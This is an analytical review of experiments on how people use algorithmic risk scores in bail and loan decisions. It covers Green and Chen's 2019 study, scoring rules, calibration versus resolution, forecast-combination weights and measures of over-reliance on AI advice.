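This does not work for the score alone, because the score does not make the decision in either half of the trial. The uncertain cases are people whom the judge kept in jail and the score would have released. In the half of the Dane County trial without the PSA, the judge set cash bail in 9.4% of cases where the recommendation was a signature bond. Each of those cases could have been an error by the judge or by the PSA, so this half alone can only place the difference between their error rates within a range 18.8 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by using both halves of the trial. They were also lucky that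 most disagreements went the other way. In 20.7% of cases the judge gave a signature bond where the recommendation was cash bail, and the outcome was available for those people.

Green and Chen avoided the problem by using only defendants whom courts had released and loans that the lender had issued. They started with 151,461 felony defendants and kept 47,141, after also removing incomplete records, people under 18 and anyone whose recorded race was neither black nor white. They could then check every prediction against an outcome. But the results for defendants may not hold for people whom the courts detained.

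### The unaided group

The simplest test compares people who see the score with different people who never do. Because people vary, this takes a lot of participants. Comparing each person's decisions with and without the score takes fewer, but it is valid only if seeing the score in one case doesn't change that person's decisions in other cases.

In Dane County the judge saw the PSA in every other case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this arrangement could distort the result, because people like to decide consistently. If a judge starts to follow a score only after seeing it in more than 60% of her cases, a trial that shows it in half of them will find no effect, even though she would follow the score if the county introduced it in every case. The trial could also understate the effect if she learns from the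 score and uses what she has learned in the cases without it, because both sets of decisions would improve and the difference between them would shrink. Imai and colleagues tested for such spillovers in Dane County and found none, but they acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect them.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split the question into four effects. Their definitions concern outcomes for patients or defendants, but they work equally well for Brier scores. Suppose four groups of people reach their fortieth case with these averages:

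| History | Brier score on case 40 |
|---|---|
| Never saw the risk score | 0.75 |
| Sees it for the first time | 0.77 |
| Has seen it every time | 0.79 |
| Saw it 39 times, then loses it | 0.76 |

The immediate effect is 0.02, the gain from seeing the risk score for the first time. The habituation effect is another 0.02, the gain from being used to it. They add up to the global effect of 0.04, which a county would want to know before introducing the score everywhere. The skilling effect is the 0.01 gain that people keep when they no longer see the score. It would be negative if they had come to depend on the score and their own judgement had got worse.

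Measuring all four requires some participants who always see the score, some who never do, and others who gain or lose it at different times. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

### Paying for honest estimates

A participant who believes the risk is 30% needs a reason to say so. Green and Chen paid by Brier score, which provides one. If *p* is what the participant believes and *q* is what she answers, the score she can expect is:

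expected score = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

Her answer affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Other rules that look reasonable can reward lying. Suppose the payment were 1 minus the distance between the answer and the outcome, without squaring it. A participant who believes the chance is 30% would then earn 0.58 on average by saying so and 0.70 by answering 0%, so a sensible one would claim to be certain.

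Participants received a fixed $2 plus 5 cents times the Brier score for each of 40 predictions. Answering 0% instead of an honest 30% every time would have cost a participant 18 cents in total. The difference in pay between an average unaided performance and copying the risk score in every pretrial case was about 11 cents. The incentive rewarded honest predictions but was weak, and participants may have learned more from the tutorial, which explained the rule and tested them on it.

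### How the 2019 experiment worked

In March 2019 Green and Chen recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After they removed anyone who failed the attention or comprehension checks, 1,156 people remained in the pretrial part and 732 in the loans part. Each person read short profiles of 40 defendants or loan applicants, drawn at random from a set of 300, and estimated each one's risk from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

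The researchers built both risk scores themselves with gradient boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The pretrial score used age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any previous failure to appear. Its AUC was 0.66, within the range for real pretrial tools. The loans score used seven facts about the applicant's finances and the loan, from records published by the company Lending Club, and had an AUC of 0.71. Borrowers defaulted on 26.0% of the loans in the sample that participants saw.

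Chance placed each participant in one of six conditions:

- *Baseline*: the profile alone.
- *RA Prediction* (RA stands for "risk assessment"): the profile and the risk score as a percentage.
- *Default*: the same, with the answer already set to the risk score, so that a participant who wanted another figure had to change it. Some courts work similarly, presuming that the score is right and asking judges to justify any override.
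- *Update*: the profile alone and a first prediction, then the risk score and a second prediction.
- *Explanation*: the profile and the risk score, with a list of the facts that had pushed it notably up or down.
- *Feedback*: the same as RA Prediction, except that participants learned what had really happened after each answer.

### The formulas

For the accuracy requirement, Green and Chen calculated how far each condition moved people from their unaided performance toward that of the score alone:

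gain = (Brier score in the condition − Baseline) / (score alone − Baseline)

In loans, the Brier score was 0.802 for RA Prediction, 0.757 for Baseline and 0.823 for the risk score alone. The gain was therefore (0.802 − 0.757) / (0.823 − 0.757) = 0.68. Any gain above 0 meets the weak form of the accuracy requirement. Only a gain above 1 would meet the strong form, because the risk score alone was more accurate than unaided people in both settings.

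Influence measures the same kind of movement in a single prediction:

influence = (final prediction − unaided prediction) / (risk score − unaided prediction)

If the unaided prediction is 30%, the risk score is 50% and the final prediction is 40%, influence is 10 / 20 = 0.5. The researchers left out cases where the risk score was within 5 points of the unaided prediction, because dividing by a tiny gap can produce extreme values. For example, with an unaided prediction of 29%, a risk score of 30% and a final prediction of 40%, influence would be 11.

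In Update, the unaided prediction was the participant's own first answer, while in the other conditions it was the Baseline group's average for that case. In those conditions, a participant who ignored the risk score could appear to follow it if her own view was on the same side of the average as the score. These coincidences should roughly cancel out over thousands of predictions, but they make influence a noisier measure than it is in Update.

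Two formulas test for bias:

influence disparity = average influence for black defendants − average influence for white defendants

deviation disparity = average of (prediction − risk score) for black defendants − the same average for white defendants

The researchers calculated influence disparity separately for cases where the risk score was above the unaided prediction and cases where it was below. A positive figure in the first set means the score raised predictions more for black defendants than for white defendants. A positive deviation disparity means people's predictions were higher, relative to the score, for black defendants than for white defendants.

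### What participants did

The table's three middle columns show the pretrial result first and the loans result second. A plus sign means people followed the requirement, a minus sign means they did the opposite, and a zero means there was no statistically significant relationship. The influence disparities are for cases where the risk score was higher than the unaided prediction. The deviation disparities are in percentage points.

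| Condition | Pretrial Brier (gain) | Loans Brier (gain) | Judged own accuracy | Judged score's accuracy | Relied more on better scores | Influence disparity | Deviation disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.750 (0) | 0.757 (0) | – | – | – | – | – |
| RA Prediction | 0.774 (0.46) | 0.802 (0.68) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | − / 0 | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| Default | like RA Prediction | like RA Prediction | 0 / − | 0 / − | 0 / 0 | positive, not significant | positive |
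| Update | 0.782 (0.60) | 0.813 (0.82) | 0 / − | − / − | 0 / 0 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| Explanation | like RA Prediction | like RA Prediction | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | − / + | positive, not significant | positive |
| Feedback | 0.751 (0.01) | 0.779 (0.33) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | − / 0 | 0.38 | 4.1 |
| Score alone | 0.803 (1) | 0.823 (1) | – | – | – | – | – |

"Like RA Prediction" means that the difference was not statistically significant. From the averages over all participants, Default and Explanation together seem to have scored about 0.777 in pretrial and 0.800 in loans. (The gain of 0.82 for Update in loans is the published one, although the published Brier scores imply 0.85.)

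Seeing the risk score generally improved people's predictions, so most conditions met the weak accuracy requirement, but none met the strong one. Answering 30% every time would have scored about 0.78 in pretrial and about 0.81 in loans. Of the four groups with published scores, only Update did better than that, and in pretrial only narrowly.

The differences between ways of presenting the score were small. Update beat RA Prediction by 0.008 in pretrial and 0.011 in loans, which is 3% and 5% of the typical spread in scores between individual predictions. The pretrial difference was only narrowly significant (*p* = 0.041) and was one of several comparisons, so it would not be convincing on its own. The loans result makes it credible, because different people doing a different task produced much the same ranking of conditions. Green and Chen estimated that Update helped as much as making the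 risk score about 1% more accurate would, and that Feedback hurt as much as making it 2.5% to 3% less accurate.

To test self-assessment, the experiment included an exit survey in which people rated their confidence in their decisions and the algorithm's accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. Confidence never rose with performance, and in two loans conditions the more confident people did worse. Each participant saw a different set of 40 cases, so the algorithm did better for some than for others, but people's ratings of it never rose with how well it had done. Such ratings are a crude measure and have statistical problems.

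Calibrated reliance requires the algorithm's influence to rise with the Brier score of its prediction. This happened in only one of ten tests, the Explanation condition for loans. In three pretrial conditions, people relied *less* on the better predictions. However, a prediction's Brier score in a single case depends partly on luck, so it is a doubtful standard.

The racial disparities followed the pattern of the researchers' earlier "Disparate Interactions" study. In RA Prediction, when the risk score was above the unaided prediction, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. A score 20 points above the unaided prediction would have raised the prediction by 10 points for a black defendant and by about 2 for a white one. When the risk score was below the unaided prediction, it reduced predictions more for white defendants in every condition, but the difference was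 significant only in Update, where it was 0.05.

Update had by far the smallest disparities. Part of the fall in influence disparity, from 0.38 to 0.07, may be because the unaided prediction was measured differently. But deviation disparity, which does not use the unaided prediction, also fell, by about three-quarters, from 2.3 points to 0.6, so the improvement was probably real.

### Why Feedback hurt and Update helped

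Feedback seems to have misled participants. An outcome is always yes or no, so a participant who answers 30% and then learns that the defendant came to court may conclude that 0% would have been the right answer. Many participants apparently reasoned this way after a single case. In pretrial, 42.9% of first answers matched the risk score exactly, but on average only 26.4% of later answers did. After the first case, answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common in pretrial and 2.8 times as common in loans.

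This was a problem because 0% is a bad answer to a 30% risk, even though it earns more than 30% does in seven cases out of ten. In those seven cases it earns 1 instead of 0.91, but in the other three it earns 0 instead of 0.51. A participant who gets feedback on one case at a time would often see 0% earn slightly more and less often see it earn much less. To see that 30% was right, a participant would have to look at a large group of people with that score and find that about 30% of them missed court.

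Update helped mostly by training people. Update participants' first predictions, made from the profile alone, averaged 0.772 in pretrial and 0.799 in loans. Baseline participants, who had the same information about each case, averaged 0.750 and 0.757. Seeing the risk score then added 0.010 to the Update average in pretrial and 0.014 in loans. Roughly 70% of Update's improvement over Baseline in pretrial, and 75% in loans, therefore came before participants saw the score for that case. Their first predictions were almost as good as those of RA Prediction participants, who could see the risk score.

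This looks like what Wang and Baiocchi call a positive skilling effect, though not a pure one. Update participants knew they were about to see the risk score and could then correct themselves, which may have changed how carefully they first answered.

In the loan task, participants may simply have learned to lower their estimates of risk. Their first predictions improved sharply after one case, which is too soon to have learned how income or interest rates affect default, but long enough to notice that the algorithm's estimate was much lower than their own. Lowering their estimates to a more realistic general level would have helped them a lot, since unaided participants did much worse than if they had answered 30% every time. In the pretrial task, the improvement was spread over the 40 cases, so people there may have learned more about which facts mattered.

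This makes it hard to use Update to measure the score's benefit. In pretrial, people's second predictions were better than their first by 0.010, but better than Baseline by 0.032.

### What the experiment could not test

The participants were lay people paid a few dollars. On average, they described themselves as between slightly and moderately familiar with criminal justice and with lending. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* lists low stakes, little need for expertise and short periods of observation as common weaknesses of laboratory studies in this field, and the experiment had all three. In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a short summary of their work, Green and Chen (2020) write that such studies cannot replace evaluation in real settings but are valuable for identifying problems that could arise there.

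Participants also had almost nothing to add to the risk score. The loan profiles contained only the seven facts that the algorithm used. The pretrial profiles contained the algorithm's five facts plus the defendant's race and gender, which the researchers included because judges see them. So the only extra facts anyone had were ones they had to disregard to meet the fairness requirement. Nobody could have spotted a "broken leg", so the experiment provides little evidence about how well judges could override a score.

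The gap in outcomes between black and white defendants was wider in the sample than in the full data, which may affect the racial comparisons. Among all released defendants in the data, 33.1% of black defendants and 25.6% of white defendants missed court or had a new arrest. In the sample of 300, the figures were 39.9% and 21.3%. To protect privacy, Green and Chen could show only defendants whose displayed facts matched those of at least two others, which may have contributed to the wider gap. Black and white defendants in the sample also differed more in their criminal records, so people may have treated them differently partly because of those records.

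Participants predicted risk but made no decisions. Raising a prediction from 20% to 30% when the true risk is 30% improves the expected Brier score, but a judge who sets bail only above 50% would release the defendant either way. Moving from 45% to 55% would change her decision. A better average Brier score could therefore leave every decision unchanged, while a small improvement could change many decisions if it came from cases near the threshold.

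The loan data did not include race, gender or age, so the researchers could test the fairness requirement only on pretrial cases. Their 2020 summary nevertheless reports disparate interactions "across all settings and treatments". The evidence supports that claim for all five pretrial conditions in which people saw the score, but it doesn't show whether people treat loan applicants the same way.

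## Whether people can judge their own accuracy and the score's

Lee and See distinguished *calibration* from *resolution* in people's trust in a machine, and the same distinction applies to people's confidence in their own predictions. A calibrated judge is right in about 80% of the cases where she feels 80% sure. A judge with good resolution is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. People can have either skill without the other. In the 2019 experiment, neither people's confidence nor their ratings of the algorithm rose with actual accuracy, but the exit survey was a poor way to measure either skill.

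### Ten defendants

Suppose three judges each predict whether ten defendants will come to court, and each is right about seven of them:

| | Confidence when right (7 cases) | Confidence when wrong (3 cases) | Average confidence | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% every time | 70% every time | 70% | 0.5 |
| Judge B | 95% every time | 85% every time | 92% | 1 |
| Judge C | 80% in four, 60% in three | 80% in one, 60% in two | 70% | 0.62 |

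The last column gives the AUC for confidence, which is calculated by pairing each right prediction with each wrong one. Judge C's predictions make 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. Her confidence was higher for the right prediction in 8 pairs, lower in 3 and equal in 10. Counting each tie as half gives (8 + 5) / 21 = 0.62.

Judge B's fault is easier to correct than Judge A's. Judge B is overconfident by 22 points, but she was less sure of her three wrong predictions than of any right one. Once she learns that she is wrong whenever she feels 85% sure, she can reverse those three predictions and get all ten right. Judge A is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can correct her predictions this way, because her confidence doesn't indicate which three are wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025) draw the same contrast for AI systems in *Beyond Accuracy*. They say that developers can often correct a system's calibration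 afterwards, but typically have to change the system or its training to improve its resolution.

Li and Steyvers also calculated how accurate a person could become by following whichever prediction is likelier to be right in each case. They did this for an AI whose confidence varies from case to case, but the calculation also applies to a judge whose confidence varies. Suppose she is right 65% of the time and the score is right 75% of the time. With a resolution of 0.5, the best she can do is follow the score in every case and get 75% right. With a resolution of 0.6, she can reach at most 75.3%, so a little self-knowledge barely improves her accuracy here. With 0.8, she can reach 80.2%. These figures rest on favorable assumptions, namely that she knows how likely she is to be right at each level of confidence and that the score is just as reliable in the cases that puzzle her.

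### Asking after every case

An evaluator can measure both skills by asking people, after each prediction, how likely their prediction is to be right and how likely the score is to be right. Forty answers are too few to judge one person's resolution, because the estimate would typically be off by about 0.1, enough to confuse 0.6 with 0.5. The average over 190 people would typically be off by less than 0.01.

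Resolution also depends on how hard the task is. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that a difference in resolution may reflect skill at the task rather than self-knowledge. Missed court dates are hard for anyone to predict. The invented score put 50 defendants at 10% and 50 at 50%. Someone who predicted from that score alone, and knew exactly how far to trust each figure, would have a resolution of only 0.74. Psychologists therefore often use the M-ratio, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. This ratio divides the resolution of a person's confidence by her ability at the task, with both on the same scale. A ratio of 1 means that her confidence reflects all the information behind her predictions.

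Green and Chen asked people to rate their confidence only once, after all 40 predictions, so the ratings can't show which predictions a person doubted. The points on their five-point scale also don't correspond to levels of accuracy, so we can't tell whether average confidence, 3.1 in the pretrial task and 3.2 in the loan task, was too high. The ratings can only show whether more confident people did better, and people who were equally confident may have chosen different numbers.

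The predictions themselves contain better evidence. A participant who puts a defendant's risk at 20% is in effect 80% sure that he will stay out of trouble, so the experiment collected 40 statements of confidence from everyone. A standard formula from weather forecasting splits the average loss, which is 1 minus the Brier score, into three parts:

average loss = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

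Here the last two terms describe the risk estimates, and resolution is in Brier points. Uncertainty is the loss from predicting the overall rate for every case. In the pretrial sample it was 0.323 × 0.677 = 0.219. Unaided participants lost 0.250, so miscalibration increased their loss by 0.031 more than telling defendants apart reduced it. In loans the excess was 0.051, partly because people generally overestimated the risk. This is stronger evidence of poor calibration than anything in the survey, but it doesn't show whether people felt less sure of their worst predictions.

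### What the 2019 survey could detect

The survey's question about the algorithm had a more basic problem. Every participant in a given task saw the same model, so only the draw of 40 cases made its record differ between them. A forecast of 30% earns a Brier score of either 0.91 or 0.51, so the typical variation is:

for one case: 0.4 × √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.18

for the average of 40 cases: 0.18 / √40 ≈ 0.03

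That amounts to about three defendants. If 9 of a participant's 40 defendants missed court or were arrested, the algorithm averaged 0.82, and if 15 did, it averaged 0.76. The test was whether the first participant rated the algorithm more highly than the second. But only participants in the Feedback condition learned what the defendants had done, so those in the other four conditions had almost no way of knowing whether their algorithm had happened to do well.

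The statistical controls made it even harder for people's ratings to track the algorithm's performance. Green and Chen compared the two while holding the participants' own performance constant, but a lucky draw of cases raised both the participant's performance and the algorithm's. In a separate analysis of the RA Prediction condition, they found that when the algorithm's score on a prediction was 0.10 higher, the participant's was about 0.11 higher in pretrial and 0.10 higher in loans. Holding the participants' performance constant therefore removed much of the variation in the algorithm's.

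In three of the ten tests, people gave *lower* ratings to an algorithm that had done better, perhaps because of the mix of cases they saw. A calibrated forecast of 10% scores 0.91 on average and one of 50% scores 0.75, so the algorithm tended to score well for participants who drew many low-risk cases. If low forecasts seemed naive to those participants, they would have rated the algorithm lower without knowing anything about its accuracy.

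The question about people's own performance was a fairer test because participants differed in skill, though luck also affected their scores. Judging by the published effect sizes, the score for a single pretrial prediction typically varied by about 0.27, so an average over 40 predictions varied by about 0.04 through chance. Roughly one in ten ordinary unaided participants would have matched the algorithm's average by luck alone. Even so, a strong link between confidence and skill should have appeared in at least one of the ten tests, and none found a positive link, although they could easily have missed a weak one.

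The 2019 result is a reason not to assume that the most confident user of a risk score is the best one. It doesn't show that people can't tell a good score from a bad one, because no participant had a bad one to compare. To test that, an experimenter would have to give some participants a worse algorithm and show everyone the outcomes. If the worse algorithm averaged 0.74 instead of 0.80, the difference would be about twice the typical effect of luck, and attentive people might notice it within 40 cases.

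### People who overrate themselves

People who overestimate their own ability may ignore good advice from a risk score. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested this with 249 people recruited online, who answered multiple-choice questions about the logic of short passages. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. The system answered four of the six questions in each batch correctly. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

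In the first batch, 101 people overestimated their score. They differed sharply from the rest:

| | Underestimated | Estimated correctly | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |

He and colleagues conclude that overestimating their own performance makes people rely too little on the AI. But participants estimated their scores after finishing the batch, and were grouped by comparing those estimates with their actual scores. Suppose everyone had guessed four out of six. People who ignored the AI would have tended to score lower, since it was usually right, and so would have been classed as overestimating. Their low reliance would then have caused the overestimation.

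Among the quarter of the study's participants with the lowest scores, 73% overestimated themselves, compared with 11% of the top quarter. Psychologists call this pattern the Dunning-Kruger effect, after the researchers who proposed that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to notice that they lack it. But the same pattern would appear if nobody had any self-knowledge and everyone guessed four, because low scorers would then overestimate themselves and high scorers would underestimate themselves.

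Half of the participants also received a tutorial between the batches, with four questions that showed them the right answer and explained why a wrong choice was wrong. Among the 87 of them who had misjudged their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, and He and colleagues credit the tutorial.

Some of that fall would have happened without the tutorial. Suppose people's errors are pure chance, with 0, 1 and 2 equally likely in each batch. The people who were wrong the first time would then have an average error of 1.5 in the first batch and 1.0 in the second. The other half of the participants answered the same four questions without feedback and could have shown how large this effect was, but the published test does not use them. Accuracy also moved toward the average in both tutored groups, falling from 73% to 55% among people who had underestimated themselves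 and rising from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the first group overconfident or put them off the AI. However, when they compared second-batch accuracy with and without the tutorial, they found no significant difference.

### Confidence with a language model's help

When people use a chatbot, they have to judge work that is only partly their own. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once for each problem. They scored about 13 on average, 3 points more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI. But they thought they had scored roughly 17, about 4 points more than they had.

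A second study, with 452 people, had its own group without AI and paid participants for accurate self-assessment. The overestimation persisted, so careless estimating is unlikely to fully explain it. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

The Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared among people using AI, but this was not an improvement, because weak and strong performers alike overestimated their results. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over whether the effect is a statistical artefact, but note that large studies have replicated it. The gap between estimated and actual scores also depends on the AI. If the AI solved nearly every problem, people who followed its answers and guessed they had scored 17 would be underestimating themselves.

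Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, proposes that people judge themselves by how good the finished work looks, and an AI can make work look good faster than it improves anyone's understanding. His review describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgement moved with the confidence an AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was gone. This could be harmful when the AI is overconfident. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models that state their confidence in words are mostly overconfident, although the finding it cites dates from 2024.

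The effect of long explanations may not carry over to courts' point tables, because a judge who sees "5 out of 6" gets no fluent argument to mistake for her own understanding. The effect of expressed confidence might carry over, since a bare number can look more certain than it is.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. For each event, participants could request advice prepared with GPT-4, from which the researchers had secretly removed one important step. They requested it 81% of the time. Plans made with the advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans made without it. But only 15% of the advised plans included the removed step, compared with 30% of the others, so people who took the advice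 often failed to notice what it lacked.

Among people who took advice, those who had felt more confident about their own planning produced slightly less complete plans. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the advice disrupted people's insight into their own performance. A simpler explanation is that confident planners copied less of a very thorough text, as the study also found, and so covered fewer of its steps. They may have judged their own ability correctly and still scored lower because they relied on it. The study also does not establish that people who declined advice had better insight, because the link between their confidence and their results could easily have arisen by chance.

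In their second study, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 participants received advice, which avoided the problem of people choosing for themselves. The advice made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. Their confidence still rose with their accuracy, with or without advice. Colombatto and colleagues call these people calibrated, but this link shows resolution. Someone can know which of her plans are better and still overrate all of them, so the result is compatible with the overestimation that Fernandes and colleagues found.

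### Why experience teaches so little

A judge could learn how accurate she is from experience if she saw enough outcomes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that she and the score disagree about 30 of every 100 defendants and the score is right about 20 of those. She would need about 70 disagreements, or about 230 cases with known outcomes, to have an 80% chance of showing that the score predicts better than she does at the usual 5% significance level. She would need about 2,300 cases to learn the same thing about a type of defendant who makes up a tenth of her caseload.

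Loan outcomes arrive slowly. In the Lending Club records that Green and Chen used, about 70% of the loans ran for 36 months and the rest for 60. Of the 421,095 loans issued in 2015, only about half had been repaid or written off by the time they collected the data. A loan officer may have approved hundreds more applications, or changed jobs, before learning whether the first loans were repaid.

Missing outcomes are a worse problem than late ones because they mislead. Suppose the judge releases the 50 invented defendants with a 10% risk and sets bail for the 50 with a 50% risk, none of whom can pay. Of the people she releases, 45 come to court, so she may well believe that she is right 90% of the time. She actually makes 30 mistakes in 100, but she sees only 5 of them, because the other 25 are people in jail who would have come to court. If she released only the safest defendants, her visible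 record would look even better. A loan officer who refuses people who would have repaid is misled in the same way.

Her evidence about the score is just as one-sided. If she releases a man rated high risk and he comes to court, she sees the score fail, but if she jails a man rated low risk, she never finds out that the score was right.

The score's average accuracy is easier to establish than a judge's own, because a county can pool many judges' cases and publish the rates at which people with each score miss court. One judge has few cases, and her decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. The right kind of practice might help, since *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that training can improve both calibration and resolution in people. A county could train judges on closed cases, whose outcomes are already on file.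 Judges would learn more from results for large groups of cases than from the single outcomes that misled the Feedback participants, but the files would still cover only people whom some court had released.

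## Whether reliance follows accuracy

A judge who knows how accurate she and the risk score are still has to decide how much to rely on the score. If the score puts a defendant's risk at 40% and she would have said 20%, she can choose either figure or one in between, and statisticians have a formula for the best compromise. When the score comes as a yes-or-no recommendation, she has to accept or reject it, and researchers disagree about what it would mean to rely on it well.

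### How far to move toward a number

Suppose the score gets a weight *w* and the judge's own forecast gets the rest:

combined forecast = *w* × score + (1 − *w*) × own forecast

With *w* at 0.5, she would say 30%. Green and Chen's measure of influence is the weight a person actually uses. The weight she should use depends on the errors of the two forecasts. If a forecast is neither too high nor too low on average, its error variance is its average squared error. The covariance of the errors is positive when the two forecasts tend to err in the same direction on the same defendants.

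Call the person's error variance *P*, the score's *S* and the covariance *C*. The combined forecast then has the error variance

*V* = *w*²*S* + (1 − *w*)²*P* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*C*

*V* is lowest where its slope is zero:

2*wS* − 2(1 − *w*)*P* + 2(1 − 2*w*)*C* = 0

Solving for *w* gives

*w* = (*P* − *C*) / (*P* + *S* − 2*C*)

Bates and Granger proposed this method in 1969, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues recount in *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of half a century of research.

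Suppose the judge's error variance is 0.04, a typical error of 20 percentage points, and the score's is 0.02, a typical error of about 14 points. The best weight then depends on how far their errors overlap:

| Covariance | Best weight on the score | Error variance, score alone | Error variance, equal weights | Error variance, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
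| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0175 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.020 |

If the errors are independent, the judge should move two-thirds of the way from 20% toward 40%, to about 33%. Although her own forecast is the worse one, she keeps some weight on it because her errors and the score's partly cancel out. With a covariance of 0.01, less of the error cancels out, and she should go to 35%. With a covariance of 0.02, her forecast is in effect the score plus extra error of her own, so she should adopt the score. The right weight therefore depends on how much her errors overlap with the score's, as well as on relative accuracy. Two equally accurate judges may need to use the same score differently if one hears from the defence attorney and the other reads only the facts that the formula already uses.

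The formula also implies that the score should get a weight above one half whenever it is more accurate than the person's own prediction. In the 2019 experiment, when the risk score shown next to the profile was higher than the unaided prediction, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. If the score predicted better than the participants for both groups, as it did overall, they gave it too little weight for both, and far too little for white defendants. The participants also had almost no facts that the algorithm lacked, so the overlap was probably large and the right weight probably well above one half.

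Calibrated reliance on a numerical score means varying the score's weight with the kind of case. Suppose the score's error variance is 0.01 for defendants with long records and 0.06 for those with short ones, while the judge's is 0.04 for both, and the errors are independent. She should give the score a weight of 0.8 for long records and 0.4 for short ones.

Systematic errors need separate treatment, because the formula assumes that neither forecast is too high or too low on average. A loan officer who overestimates every risk by 12 points and gives the score a weight of two-thirds still ends up 4 points too high. She would do better to lower her own forecasts by 12 points before combining them with the score.

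Nobody can observe a defendant's true risk, only whether he came to court, but this does not affect the best weight. Luck in the outcome adds the same amount to both variances and to the covariance, so it cancels out of the formula. If it adds 0.18, the variances in the second row of the table become 0.22 and 0.20 and the covariance becomes 0.19. The best weight is then 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75, as before.

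Luck makes the variances and the covariance harder to estimate from a small number of cases. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) notes that they are typically unknown or hard to estimate even in ordinary forecasting. Forecasters have found for decades that a plain average often does better than carefully estimated weights, a result that Wang and colleagues call the "forecast combination puzzle". Going halfway between the two forecasts is therefore a reasonable rule for a judge who knows little about either. In the invented example, this achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement over the score alone if the errors are independent. It gives no improvement if the covariance is 0.01, and does worse than the score alone if the covariance is higher.

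### Following the score when it is right

Appropriate reliance on a yes-or-no recommendation usually means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that researchers in several fields still commonly define over-reliance as accepting wrong recommendations, or as delegating to a system when that is undesirable.

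Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, saw a flaw in counting how often people follow correct advice. A person who reaches the right answer before an AI system gives her the same one seems to have relied on the advice, although she may have ignored it. They also thought it mattered ethically whether a wrong decision came from bad advice or from a person who would have been wrong anyway. So they had people decide, see the advice and then decide again, and they counted only the cases where the first decision and the advice differed.

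That leaves four outcomes, which von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) set out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. If the person was wrong and the advice right, she can switch (correct AI reliance) or stay (incorrect self-reliance). If she was right and the advice wrong, she can stay (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). Two ratios summarise them:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where only the advice was right

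relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / cases where only the person was right

In the earlier example of 100 defendants, a judge and a score were both right about 55 and both wrong about 15, while only the score was right about 20 and only the judge about 10. Suppose she keeps her answer whenever the score agrees with it, switches in 14 of the 20 cases where only the score is right, and stands firm in 4 of the 10 where only she is right. Researchers could describe her in all of these ways:

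| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the score | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Followed the score when it was right | 69 / 75 | 92% |
| Rejected the score when it was wrong | 4 / 25 | 16% |
| Reliance level | 20 / 30 | 67% |
| Relative AI reliance | 14 / 20 | 70% |
| Relative self-reliance | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 18 / 30 | 60% |
| Final accuracy | 73 / 100 | 73% |

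Her 92% looks like excellent judgment about when to trust the score, but in 55 of those 69 cases she already agreed with it. She looks gullible at 16%, although in 15 of the 25 cases she had made the same mistake before seeing the score.

Agreement rates from real studies are just as hard to interpret as those in invented examples. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 15,000 diagnostic decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies. Clinicians and AI systems agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied a lot between the studies. Clinicians could have reached many of the matching decisions without the AI.

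Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance have to be read together, because they add up to about 100% for anyone who follows the score in a random share of disagreements. Someone who follows it in a random 70%, for example, can expect a relative AI reliance of 70% and a relative self-reliance of 30%. A sum above 100% is evidence that the person can tell good advice from bad. The judge in the table has a sum of 110%, which is only slightly better than chance.

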